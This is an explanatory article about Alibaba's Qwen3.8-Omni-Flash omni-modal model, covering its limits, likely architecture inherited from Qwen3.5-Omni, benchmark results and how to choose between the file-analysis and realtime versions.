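# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, an omni-modal model with a one-million-token context window

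## What Alibaba released in September 2026

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is an AI model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba. It takes in text, images, audio and video, separately or together, and answers in text. Alibaba released it on 18 September 2026 as a hosted service. Customers send material over the internet to the model, which runs on Alibaba's computers, and pay by the amount processed. According to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026), the model can work with up to one million tokens at a time. Alibaba Cloud's *Omni-modal overview* gives the practical limits as three hours of audio or two hours of video.

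A second model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, holds live conversations and answers in speech as well as text. DoNews' *阿里千问发布全模态大模型Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026) reports that it launched the same day, though the article carries a notice that an AI model wrote it. By November 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed both models together.

Alibaba also promoted two open-source toolkits with the release. According to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), a Chinese news report from launch day, Qwen-MM-Plugins is for long workflows and Qwen-Live Harness is for real-time interaction. Qwen's release notes (2026) date the first version of the plugins to 3 August, more than six weeks before the model. On 3 September, the plugins gained a tool that builds a searchable memory of the speakers, dialogue, sounds and events in long videos.

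### The basic terms, using one recorded meeting

Take a one-hour project meeting, recorded on video, in which somebody presents slides. It contains several modalities, meaning kinds of input or output. The voices are audio, the camera picture is video, a slide saved as a picture is an image, and the agenda is text. The older way to get minutes out of all this was to chain separate programs: one turned the speech into text, another read the slides, and a language model worked from what those two produced. If the presenter points at a chart and says "this figure is wrong", the transcript keeps the words and loses the figure. An omni-modal model is a single model trained to take all four modalities, so the remark and the chart reach it together. (Whether it then picks out the right figure is something to test.)

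The model reads and writes in tokens, small units that represent text, sound and pictures, and Alibaba bills by the token. In a sample call in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* guide, a short voice recording was 114 tokens and the text sent with it was 57. The reply used 469 tokens, of which 416 were reasoning that the model wrote out first and 53 were the answer. The model writes out its reasoning in thinking mode, which is on by default, and Alibaba bills the reasoning as output.

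The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can hold at once, including the recording, the earlier questions and answers, and the reply in progress. By the fourth question about the meeting, the recording and the first three exchanges already take up part of the window.

A company with hundreds of meetings would use its own program to upload them through an API, the interface a program uses to make requests to a hosted model. Alibaba offers this model through two APIs, Chat Completions and Responses. The guide's sample code uses OpenAI's software library, so a team with a program written for OpenAI's models can keep much of it and change the address, the key and the model's name.

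Suppose somebody wants the agreed deadlines added to the team's calendar. The model cannot edit the calendar itself. With function calling, it outputs a request for a named tool, and the user's software runs that tool and returns the result. An agent is a model that plans and carries out a task over many such steps. A harness is the software around the model that runs the steps and gives the model tools, files and memory. The two toolkits are part of this surrounding software.

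Open weights are model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that a developer publishes for download so that others can run the model themselves. With open weights, a company can process a recording of a confidential board meeting on its own computers instead of sending it to an outside provider.

### From understanding media to producing work

Alibaba aims to move omni-modal models from understanding content to acting as agents that plan tasks, call tools and complete creative work, according to 钛媒体's *阿里发布 Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash 全模态模型*. The report lists video editing, music videos, film production and commentary, and turning recordings into illustrated summaries. These uses all build on more general abilities in programming, text-based office work and operating graphical interfaces.

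For the meeting, that would mean asking for the minutes, the calendar entries and a two-minute highlights clip in one request. The model returns only text, so it has to direct editing software to make the clip. A buyer is therefore judging the tools and the harness as well as the model's understanding of the recording, and a good summary of a video is weak evidence that the same setup can edit one.

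### The line of omni models

The line began in March 2025 with Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weights model that took in text, images, audio and video and answered in text and speech. Qwen3-Omni followed in September 2025. Qwen's model card lists the same four inputs, with replies streamed in text and natural speech. The software developer Simon Willison described it the week it was released as a 30-billion-parameter model with weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. The main version was a 70.5-gigabyte download, which he thought relatively accessible for expensive home machines. The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Omni* gave its transcription limit as 30 minutes of audio.

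Qwen3.5-Omni, from March 2026, was a much larger step in length. It came in three versions (Plus, Flash and Light) with a context window of 256,000 tokens. According to Qwen team figures in The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, the window could hold more than ten hours of audio, or a little over 400 seconds of 720p video at one picture per second. Alibaba's hosted service, however, accepts at most three hours of audio or one hour of video. An hour is nine times 400 seconds, so the service presumably uses fewer or smaller pictures to fit that much video in.

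For someone choosing among the hosted models, the service's limits are the ones that count. Alibaba Cloud and its overview of the omni models give these for the three latest generations:

| | Qwen3-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.5-Omni | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest audio | 20 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Longest video | 150 seconds | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Media in one request | Text plus one other modality | Any combination | Any combination |
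| Spoken input, languages and dialects | 19 | 113 | 113 |
| Thinking mode | Optional | No | On by default |
| Web search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output | Text and speech | Text and speech | Text |

The context window grew roughly fourfold between the last two columns, but the video limit only doubled and the audio limit stayed the same. A customer with a five-hour recording of a hearing still has to split it. The larger window is more useful for processing the same recording in finer detail, working with several recordings and documents together, or keeping an agent's long history of tool calls and results.

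The new model also lacks the speech output its predecessors had. Alibaba Cloud still directs customers to Qwen3.5-Omni for spoken replies about an uploaded file and to the Realtime model for live conversation. Existing Qwen3.5-Omni users therefore cannot always replace it with the new model, even if the average gain of more than 26% that Alibaba reported over Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus holds up.

### Its place in the Qwen3.8 family

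The "3.8" refers to a generation of Qwen models released in late summer 2026. The largest, Qwen3.8-Max, was released first, on 3 August. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time, and a context window of one million tokens, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026). This gap between total and active parameters is typical of a mixture of experts, a design that reduces the computation needed by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

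Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model in the same family, followed on 26 August. 第一财经's *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026) reports that it is a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters in the main model, of which 6 billion are active per token. A further 51 billion are in an "n-gram embedding", roughly a large table of stored values for short runs of tokens.

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which accepts audio, is easy to confuse with Qwen3.8-Flash. Alibaba calls Qwen3.8-Flash "multimodal", but Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-flash* page lists only text, images and video as inputs. Given the recorded meeting, Qwen3.8-Flash could use the slides and the faces, but not what anybody said.

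Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash may be Qwen3.8-Flash with audio input added, but none of the launch reports confirms this. It's a reasonable guess because the two models have similar names, appeared within a month of each other, and have the same lowest input price, 0.8 yuan per million tokens. Without confirmation, the 125 billion figure can't be assumed to be the size of the omni model.

The same uncertainty applies to the million-token window. For Qwen3.8-Flash, 第一财经 reports a native window of 262,144 tokens that a technique called YaRN can extend to a million, whereas Alibaba Cloud describes the full million as native. The difference matters because a model can become less reliable on inputs longer than most of those it was trained on. It is not publicly known which description fits the omni model, so anyone who plans to fill the window would do better to test it with material of that length than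 to rely on good results from short clips.

### What is disclosed and what is not

Alibaba's documentation for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash mostly covers what a customer needs to call the model: inputs and outputs, length limits, languages, interfaces and sample code. As far as is known in early December 2026, Alibaba has not published the model's weights, its parameter count or a technical report on how the team built and trained it. The launch-day reports describe the toolkits as open source and the model as available on Alibaba's platform, so someone who downloads Qwen-MM-Plugins does not get the model itself.

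Alibaba also documented its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, thinly. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the model had appeared without a technical report or model card, and that Alibaba had not disclosed its training data, methods or knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model has learned nothing new). But Alibaba promised to release that model's weights under a custom licence, and by 15 August 第一财经 had run a headline saying Qwen3.8 was open. Qwen has also posted weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for a related model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, under a separate community licence. Releasing the omni model's weights there would fit this pattern, and Hugging Face would be the first place to check for them, since the team was still adding to Qwen's *Collections* there in early December.

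The newest models belong to the next generation, Qwen4. On 4 December, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported open weights under Apache 2.0 for a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It accepts text, images and video but, again, not audio, so it does not replace Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash for recordings in which the speech matters, despite its higher version number. For an organisation that has to run its models in-house and needs them to process sound, the option within this family is probably still Qwen3-Omni from 2025, which is limited to much shorter recordings.

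Because of the missing disclosures, outsiders cannot inspect the model or rerun it under fixed conditions. They can only test it through the API, where Alibaba controls what is running. Explanations of how the model works have to rely on what the team published about earlier models, and some details may have changed since.

### Where it is available

As of November 2026, Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash in six regions: Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia, while Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni-Flash are available only in Beijing and Singapore. Each region has its own web address and requires an API key issued there.

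A region on this list may not support every function. Alibaba Cloud supports web search for the sibling Qwen3.8-Flash only in Beijing and Singapore, not in the other four regions. The region alone also doesn't determine where processing happens. Alibaba sells Qwen3.8-Flash in Frankfurt with either an "EU" or a "Global" deployment scope, and in Tokyo with only the "Global" one. The omni model may differ on these points, so a European buyer who picks Frankfurt for legal reasons should confirm the scope for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash before sending it any recordings.

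## How one model takes in text, pictures and sound

Alibaba has not explained the internal design of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes its predecessor, Qwen3.5-Omni, which has the latest published design in the line. That model has one encoder for sound and one for pictures, which convert their input into the same kind of internal data as text. A large language model called the Thinker processes all of this data and writes the answer, and another model, the Talker, turns the answer into speech.

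A user might upload an eight-second clip from the recorded meeting and type, "Which figure is wrong?" In the clip, the presenter points at a bar on a chart and says "this figure is wrong", and a colleague groans over the last word.

### Sound becomes 50 tokens

The software first resamples the soundtrack to 16,000 measurements per second, or 128,000 for the clip. From these it computes a spectrogram, a grid showing the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands. The grid gets a new column every 10 milliseconds, so the clip fills about 800 columns. The audio encoder, AuT (Audio Transformer), reduces the number of columns sixteenfold and outputs 50 audio tokens. Each token covers about 160 milliseconds, which works out to 6.25 tokens per second.

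An audio token is a list of numbers and doesn't stand for a word, so there is no transcript at this point. The presenter's remark lasts perhaps a second and a half, so nine or ten tokens cover it, and the last few also cover the groan.

The team trained AuT from scratch on 40 million hours of audio, paired with transcripts from the speech recognition model Qwen3-ASR. About 35% of the material was Chinese, 35% English and the rest in other languages. Using a model was probably the only practical way to transcribe that much audio, but AuT may have learned Qwen3-ASR's habitual mistakes, for example with unusual names. The team also varied how much surrounding sound the encoder could use during training, so it can process both uploaded files and live streams, where later sound isn't available yet.

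### Matching the picture to the sound

The vision encoder comes from Qwen3.5, the text-and-vision model the team built the omni model on. The software samples still frames from the video at a rate that varies with the material, and the encoder turns patches of each frame into tokens. Anything that happens between two frames is lost, so if the presenter's finger touches the bar for half a second and the frames are a second apart, the model may have no picture of it.

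The sound and picture tokens then go into one interleaved sequence, and the model needs a way to match tokens from the same moment. Qwen3.5-Omni does this partly with position numbers. Each token from a frame has a number for time, one for height and one for width. The time number goes up by one every 160 milliseconds, the length of an audio token. A frame taken 3.2 seconds into the clip has time number 20, and so does the audio token that starts then. A technique called TM-RoPE builds these numbers into how the network compares tokens, so that the comparison reflects how far apart the tokens are in time and space.

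The team found that position numbers alone worked poorly for long videos. An hour of video spans 22,500 time steps, so when frames are two seconds apart, the numbers increase by 12 or 13 per frame. To learn from such sparse numbers, a model needs training videos spread evenly over many frame rates, which are expensive to prepare. Qwen3.5-Omni therefore also gets the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each group of video tokens. In audio, the team inserted these timestamps at random intervals.

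The timestamps make the input slightly longer, but according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, they help the model locate events more precisely, especially in long recordings. They probably also help when a user asks for times in the answer, since the model can use the written times in its input instead of working them out from position numbers.

### The Thinker and its experts

The Thinker receives the clip's timestamps, frame tokens and audio tokens in order, followed by the typed question. It then generates the answer one token at a time. Its central operation is attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and draws information from those that matter most. When the Thinker produces the name of the wrong figure, it can draw on the sound of the word "this" and the frame patches showing the finger and the bar.

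The Thinker is a mixture of experts. In many of its layers, a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of the layer's sub-networks, or experts. The team gives only a rough size for Qwen3.5-Omni, "hundreds of billions of parameters". Vultr, a cloud provider, gives more detail for two related text-and-vision models, listing 512 experts for both the largest Qwen3.8 model and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For each token, the router picks 10 of them, and one shared expert is always active.

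Flash-Next thus uses about 6 billion of its 125 billion main parameters on any one token. The rest still have to be stored, so the design saves far more computation than memory. The sub-networks are called "experts", but there need not be one for speech and another for charts, since a router learns during training which ones to use.

### The Talker, and keeping the voice in step with the text

If the user wants to hear the answer, the Talker produces speech while the Thinker is still writing. The Talker receives the text along with the Thinker's internal representations of the recording and the earlier conversation, so it can adjust pace, loudness and emotion to the situation, which a speech program given only the text could not do reliably. An instruction describing a voice, or a sample of one, sets how the Talker sounds.

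The Talker generates speech as tokens. For each short stretch of sound, it first predicts a coarse token, and a small module then adds tokens for the fine detail. A convolutional network, a fairly light kind of neural network, converts the tokens into a sound wave piece by piece.

Text and speech tokens don't come at the same rate. Suppose ten seconds of speech takes 10 text tokens and 60 speech tokens. In another language, ten seconds might take 20 text tokens. The earlier Qwen3-Omni handled text and speech on two parallel tracks, and the mismatch could lead to skipped words, wrong pronunciations and garbled numbers.

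Qwen3.5-Omni puts text and speech tokens into a single sequence under a rule called Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment (ARIA). At every point in the sequence, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens so far can't exceed the ratio for the whole reply. In the example the overall ratio is 6, so the first four text tokens can be accompanied by at most 24 speech tokens. This lets the text run ahead of the speech but keeps the speech from getting ahead of the words it has to pronounce. The ratio is easy to compute in training, where the complete reply is available. In live use the reply is still being generated, so the model presumably follows the pattern it learned.

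Speech became slightly more accurate. On SEED, which measures how many words a model gets wrong when it reads text aloud in a voice copied from a sample, the English error rate fell from 1.39% for Qwen3-Omni to 1.26% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the larger version, and the Chinese rate fell from 1.07% to 0.99%. The comparison includes no version of Qwen3.5-Omni without ARIA, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from ARIA.

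The delay before the first sound is short when the servers aren't busy. The team's theoretical figures for the smaller Flash version are 235 milliseconds after audio input and 426 after video. With eight video requests at once, the delay rises to 1,625 milliseconds.

### What a chain of separate models loses and gains

A chain that passes on only a transcript would lose both the figure and the groan in the clip. A more careful chain could add the time of each word and a description of the frame at that time. But its builder has to decide in advance what to pass on, and someone building a program to write meeting minutes may not have thought to include pointing gestures.

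Some evidence suggests that the Thinker receives more than just words from audio. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 82.2% on MMAU, which has questions about speech, sound effects and music, and 72.4% on RUL-MuchoMusic, which is only about music. A transcript would help little with most of these questions.

The benefit is smaller on general questions about video. On VideoMME, the Plus version scored 81.9% from the pictures alone and 83.7% with the soundtrack, and Flash went from 77.0% to 79.3%. A chain that supplied good subtitles with the frames might recover part of that roughly two-point gain. The team did not test one, so these results don't measure how much better the single model is than a well-built chain.

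A big advantage of a chain is that people can inspect what passes between its parts. If the minutes contain the wrong deadline, a reader can check the transcript to see whether the recogniser transcribed the date wrongly or the text model misused it. The builder can then replace the part that failed and keep the other. With an omni model, people can inspect only the recording and the answer. Asking the model for a transcript afterwards produces a new output, which may differ from whatever the first answer was based on.

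A chain also gives the text model typed words, and Qwen's models answer typed questions better than spoken ones. During training, the team found "a substantial gap" in answer quality between typed and spoken versions of the same questions, especially in conversation. It added a training stage to narrow the gap but did not publish the gap's size before or after. A user who can choose will therefore probably get better answers by uploading the recording and typing the question, as in the example.

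A single model should in principle handle overlapping voices better than a chain of separate models, because a recogniser usually has to reduce them to one line of text. But Qwen3-Omni was still weak at this in December 2025, when Qwen (2025) updated it and listed speech recognition with several speakers and reading text in video among the areas it planned to improve. The meeting clip needs both abilities. An archive of lectures with one clear speaker and no slides loses much less when a chain processes it, and its owner may value the transcript more than anything the omni model could add.

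### How the team trained Qwen3.5-Omni

The Thinker's language model started with the parameters of Qwen3.5, which had already learned text and vision, and the team added the audio encoder. TechNode calls Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash a "native" omni-modal model, and the team uses the same word for Qwen3.5-Omni. For Qwen3.5-Omni, at least, "native" means that one network was trained on all the modalities together, though not from the beginning.

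The main training had three stages. In the first, the team froze the language model and trained only the encoders and the adapters that connect them to it. In the second, the team trained the whole model on about 4 trillion tokens, in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. In the third, the team raised the maximum sequence length to 262,144 tokens and used a larger share of long audio and video.

Audio made up the largest share of the second-stage mixture, at 1.99 trillion tokens, followed by images at 0.95 trillion and text at 0.92 trillion. Video with its soundtrack, the material most like the meeting clip, came to 0.29 trillion, or about 7% of the total, and silent video to 0.14 trillion. The model can combine what it learned from speech and from pictures, so it isn't necessarily weak on such clips, but it had far fewer examples for learning skills that depend on exact timing between the two.

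Further training then taught the model to follow instructions. The team first trained separate specialist models for text tasks, vision and audio, and used their answers to teach the single model. The next stage used questions in both typed and spoken form. The model answered the typed version, and the team trained it to give the same answer to the spoken one. The last stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, on conversations with many turns, because the team had seen the model switch languages without being asked, change its persona and follow instructions less well as a conversation went on.

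Alibaba trained the Talker separately, starting with more than 20 million hours of speech in many languages. Later stages used higher-quality recordings and human judgments of which of two spoken replies was better.

### Whether sound weakens text and vision

Adding a modality can cost a model some of what it knew before, because the same parameters have to serve more purposes. The team checked for this by comparing Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, a model of the same size without audio. Some of the scores in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, where higher is better, are:

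| Test | What it measures | Without audio | Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 51.1 | 52.6 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calling | 66.1 | 63.3 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Long documents with pictures | 59.7 | 57.5 |
| LVBench | Long video | 68.6 | 71.2 |
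| MME-VideoOCR | Reading text in video | 74.2 | 77.0 |

The omni model is slightly weaker on text than the model it was compared with, although the team describes their text skills as on par. It scored lower on 12 of the 14 text tests, tied on one and won one, and the average loss was about 1.4 points. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be noise, but noise should raise some scores as well as lower others. On still images, the omni model scored lower on 15 tests and higher on 8, with one tie. On video, it scored higher on all six tests, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, even though these tests used the pictures without the sound. Training on video and audio together seems to have helped with moving pictures.

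The largest loss was five points, in reasoning over long texts, although the loss on LongBench v2, another long-text test, was only 0.6. Someone who works mostly with contracts and reports, and occasionally with a recording, has some reason to keep a text model for the documents.

These results don't carry over to the smaller models. Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash scored below Plus on every text test. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, Flash scored 59.0 and Plus scored 84.4. The comparison includes no model of Flash's size without audio, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the smaller network and how much from adding audio. The same question is open for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

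### How recent Qwen models make long inputs affordable

With ordinary attention, the network compares every token with every earlier one. A million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons in each layer, and doubling the input quadruples that number. The network must also keep data on every earlier token in fast memory while it writes the answer.

Qwen3.5-Omni has a hybrid design that reduces both demands by using a method called Gated DeltaNet (GDN) in some layers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) contains the team's fullest explanation of the method, as used in Flash-Next. In that model, three of every four layers use GDN.

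A GDN layer does not keep its data on every earlier token. It keeps a table of numbers $S$ whose size never changes, and in it stores links between "keys" $k$ (roughly, what to look up) and "values" $v$ (what to find there). For each new token it makes three calculations:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha S, \qquad e = v - \tilde{S}^{\top}k, \qquad S_{\text{new}} = \tilde{S} + \beta\, k e^{\top}$$

The first step fades the old contents by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second looks up what the table already holds for this key and computes the error $e$, its difference from the new value. The third writes a share $\beta$ of that error back into the table. If a slide stays on screen for a minute, the layer can mostly update an existing entry instead of storing the slide again for every frame. The computation per token stays the same however long the recording is.

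A table of fixed size can't hold everything exactly, so the remaining quarter of the layers can still look up individual earlier tokens. The team tested this mixture by comparing three models, each with 25 billion parameters, on nine tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9, a hybrid whose other layers could look back only 128 tokens averaged 51.2, and the GDN hybrid averaged 53.8. At this scale, the GDN hybrid therefore scored better than full attention with less computation, although it did slightly worse on one of the two coding tests.

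Flash-Next also makes those remaining layers selective, using Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA). A small component, the indexer, groups the earlier tokens into blocks of four and scores each block's relevance to the current token. The layer then attends only to the 512 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus any tokens left over at the end. At a million tokens, that is about 0.2% of the input.

The team first trained the indexer alone, on about 2 billion tokens, to find the blocks that matter by predicting where full attention would go. In a smaller test model, switching to the selected blocks right after this kind of training made the model clearly worse. The team then trained all of Flash-Next with the selection in place, on about 200 billion more tokens. Its prediction error ended up almost the same as the full-attention version's.

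At a million tokens, QSA makes the attention step 7.6 times faster while the model takes in the input and 4.9 times faster while it writes. The whole model speeds up by less. The indexer still scores every block for every token, so its work also quadruples when the input doubles, though it does far less work to begin with.

The gains begin at around 64,000 tokens. Three hours of audio takes up 67,500 tokens at Qwen3.5-Omni's rate, so a design like this would do little for most sound recordings. It would help more with long videos, large collections of files and agents with a long history.

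A model that can process a long input may still fail to find things in it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports two retrieval tests of Flash-Next, both with text. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine items planted in a long text, Flash-Next scored above 99% up to 256,000 tokens and 93.0% between 512,000 and a million. MRCR is harder because the text contains eight nearly identical items and the model has to return the right one. On this test, Flash-Next scored 93.0% at 256,000 tokens, 40.5% at 512,000 and 26.4% at a million.

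The score collapsed beyond 256,000 tokens, and it seems more likely that this happened because the team trained with sequences of that length than because of the sparse selection. The version with full attention did worse at both of the longer lengths. The MRCR result is the more worrying one for recordings, because ten weekly meetings about the same project contain many nearly identical remarks about deadlines, and a user will usually want a particular one.

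### What this tells us about Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash

Alibaba Cloud's documentation supports a few inferences about the network inside Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. The model accepts speech in 113 languages and dialects, the same number as Qwen3.5-Omni, so its audio encoder may be the same or closely related. It writes out its reasoning by default, which Qwen3.5-Omni could not do, so its later training must have been different. It returns only text, so it does not need a Talker. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime needs a component that does the Talker's job, which may be built differently.

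The attention design is harder to guess, because the clues conflict. According to the announcement of Flash-Next support in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 models combine GDN with a form of full attention called Gated Attention, and Flash-Next is an early preview of the Qwen4 design. By that account, an omni model from the 3.8 generation would have GDN but not QSA. But the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash reportedly has the same parameter counts as Flash-Next. If Alibaba built the omni model from Qwen3.8-Flash, the omni model might have QSA.

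Neither clue mentions Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. Qwen's model card describes Flash-Next as an image and text model, so if the two are related, Alibaba must have added an audio encoder and trained the model extensively on sound. The speeds and retrieval scores above are for Flash-Next and can't be assumed to apply to the omni model.

Customers can check the inference that the new model encodes sound at the old rate. The API returns the number of audio tokens with each reply, and at the old rate a 100-second recording should come to about 625. A match wouldn't prove that the encoder is the same, because Alibaba could bill for a different number of tokens than the model processes.

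## Choosing between file analysis and live conversation

Analyzing a finished recording and holding a live conversation require different models. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash could write the minutes of a project meeting from a recording, while Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime could answer questions aloud during the meeting.

Alibaba Cloud recommends other models for three narrower jobs. Qwen3.5-Omni gives spoken replies to uploaded files, Qwen-Audio holds live conversations without pictures, and LiveTranslate interprets between languages. The question in the second column will usually settle the choice:

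| Model | Deciding question | Input | Output | Thinking mode | Tools | Voice cloning | Languages and dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Is a written answer about a file enough? | Text, images, audio, video | Text | On by default | Functions, web search | No | 113 understood |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime | Will people talk to it live and show it things? | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech | None documented | Functions or web search | Yes | 113 understood, 36 spoken |
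| Qwen3.5-Omni | Must the reply to a file be spoken? | Text, images, audio, video | Text, speech | No | Web search; functions only in Beijing, with text output | Yes | 113 understood, 36 spoken |
| Qwen-Audio Realtime | Is it live talk with nothing to look at? | Text, audio | Text, speech | No | Functions, web search | Yes | Not listed |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | Should it repeat people's words in another language? | Audio, images | Text, speech | None documented | None documented | Documented for version 3.5 | 60, of which 29 spoken |

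The omni models understand speech in 113 languages but speak only 36, which matters for customer service. A caller can ask a question in Greek or Ukrainian, but the models can't speak either language, so they have to answer in text or in another language.

With voice cloning, the customer supplies a short reference clip and the model speaks in that voice. Consent and misuse belong in the checks before deployment. Alibaba Cloud doesn't support voice cloning on the dated snapshot versions of Qwen3.5-Omni, so a company that uses a snapshot to avoid unannounced changes can't use a cloned voice. According to Alibaba Cloud, LiveTranslate's 3.5 version can clone the speaker's voice, so that the translation sounds like the same person in another language.

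Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash can't produce speech, so a team that takes a program written for Qwen3.5-Omni and changes only the model's name won't get the voice it requests. The team can stay with Qwen3.5-Omni, or have the new model write the answer and pass it to a separate speech program. Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, for example, lets users control emotion and pace through instructions, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026). A separate program can't match its tone to the recording as Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker can, but that's probably a small loss for reading minutes aloud, and the team gains the newer model's reasoning and longer video limit.

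Location may also decide the matter. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime* lists only Beijing and Singapore for the live models, against six regions for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

### How a live conversation runs

A program first opens a connection and sends its settings, such as the voice, the instructions and the method for detecting turns. It then sends audio in short pieces, each a tenth of a second long in one of Alibaba's samples. The reply comes back as small pieces of speech with matching text, so playback can start before the model has finished the sentence.

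For video, Alibaba suggests sending one image per second. The images for a question should arrive before the server detects that the user has stopped speaking. Otherwise, someone who asks "What's wrong with this?" and only then holds up a chart may get an answer based on the wrong image. An optional setting combines the visual data and cuts video tokens to a quarter. Alibaba recommends it for tasks that don't depend on fine visual detail, so it doesn't suit reading figures off a slide.

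There are three kinds of connection. WebSocket suits programs running on a company's own servers. WebRTC suits browsers and has built-in echo cancellation and noise reduction. Alibaba recommends AOQ for apps that need steady response times over weak networks.

The live model can call functions and use remote tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP calls need approval by default. The model can also search the web, but not in the same session as the other tools, so developers must provide their own search function if an assistant has to both check a calendar and look up the weather.

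According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime Python SDK*, a separate speech recognition model produces the transcript of the user's speech when a program requests one. The transcript can therefore show the wrong date for a deadline when the omni model got it right, or the reverse. For investigating a bad answer, it helps to have kept the audio as well as the transcript.

### Deciding whose turn it is

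The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is `server_vad` (voice activity detection), which relies only on sound. Once the user has been silent for a set time, 800 milliseconds in Alibaba's samples, the server starts the reply. If the presenter asks, "Can we move the deadline to..." and pauses for a second to look at the calendar, the model will answer the unfinished question. A longer wait prevents this but delays every reply. For the Qwen3.5 live models, Alibaba Cloud suggests 500 to 600 milliseconds where people give short answers, such as when a bank confirms a customer's details.

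The `semantic_vad` setting also considers the meaning of the words and ignores filler words and background noise. It can filter out too much, such as a customer's plain "yes", and fail to respond. For such cases the new model has a variant, `semantic_vad_ec`, which responds more readily to speech and is easier to interrupt. Alibaba recommends it for customer service and business calls. The variant presumably also reacts to more speech that wasn't meant for it, so `semantic_vad` may work better in a meeting room with side conversations.

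In manual mode, the program marks the end of each turn, usually when the user releases a button. This avoids wrong guesses about when the user has finished, though it feels more like using a walkie-talkie than having a conversation. WebRTC doesn't support manual mode.

The same detection handles interruptions. When a user talks over a reply, the server signals that speech has started. The user's device may still hold unplayed audio from the reply, which Alibaba's sample code deletes immediately. If a developer leaves that step out, the assistant keeps talking after the server has detected the interruption.

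With loudspeakers, the microphone also picks up the assistant's voice, which the server can mistake for the user's. A sample program in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio real-time voice model* offers two ways to deal with this. One switches off the microphone during replies, so the user cannot interrupt. The other allows interruptions but assumes the user wears headphones. A connection with echo cancellation is a better fit for a speaker on a meeting table.

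Qwen-Audio has its own meaning-based detection, called `smart_turn`. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio-Realtime WebSocket access* recommends the second version. Qwen-Audio 3.0 can also use an advance recording of the intended user to follow that person's voice and block others, which would help in a car or a busy shop.

### Delay and memory

Alibaba's guide gives no response time for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime. If the model is about as fast as Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash (235 milliseconds in theory), a user would hear the reply start about a second after they stop speaking, plus network time. Most of that second would be the 800-millisecond wait for silence. Alibaba's software library reports the delay before the first text and the first sound of each reply, so customers can measure it on their own connections. For LiveTranslate, Alibaba Cloud gives a delay of 2.3 seconds at best.

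A live session can last up to 120 minutes, after which the server closes the connection. But the model keeps at most the last 600 seconds of audio and 240 seconds of video frames, and no more than 100 turns with audio or 50 with video. In an hour-long meeting, it would lose the opening remarks long before the end.

The total input limit is 196,608 tokens, about a fifth of the file model's window, but audio reaches its ten-minute limit first. Ten minutes of audio takes only 4,200 tokens at Alibaba's rate for live use, so the cap was presumably chosen for speed or cost. When text, pictures and tool results push the total over the token limit, the server drops the oldest history and continues. It returns an error only if a single turn is too long by itself.

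Using both models makes sense for a meeting assistant. The live model can answer questions about the last few minutes while the program saves the recording, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash can write the meeting minutes from the complete file afterwards.

### What Qwen-Live Harness adds

The software around the model has to do much of the work described above, including capturing microphone and camera input, discarding interrupted speech, running the tools and opening a new session after two hours. Qwen-Live Harness presumably handles some of this, but the launch report from 凤凰网科技 describes only its general purpose. A developer should check which of these jobs the toolkit covers before relying on it. For simple cases, the sample programs in the guide are a working alternative.

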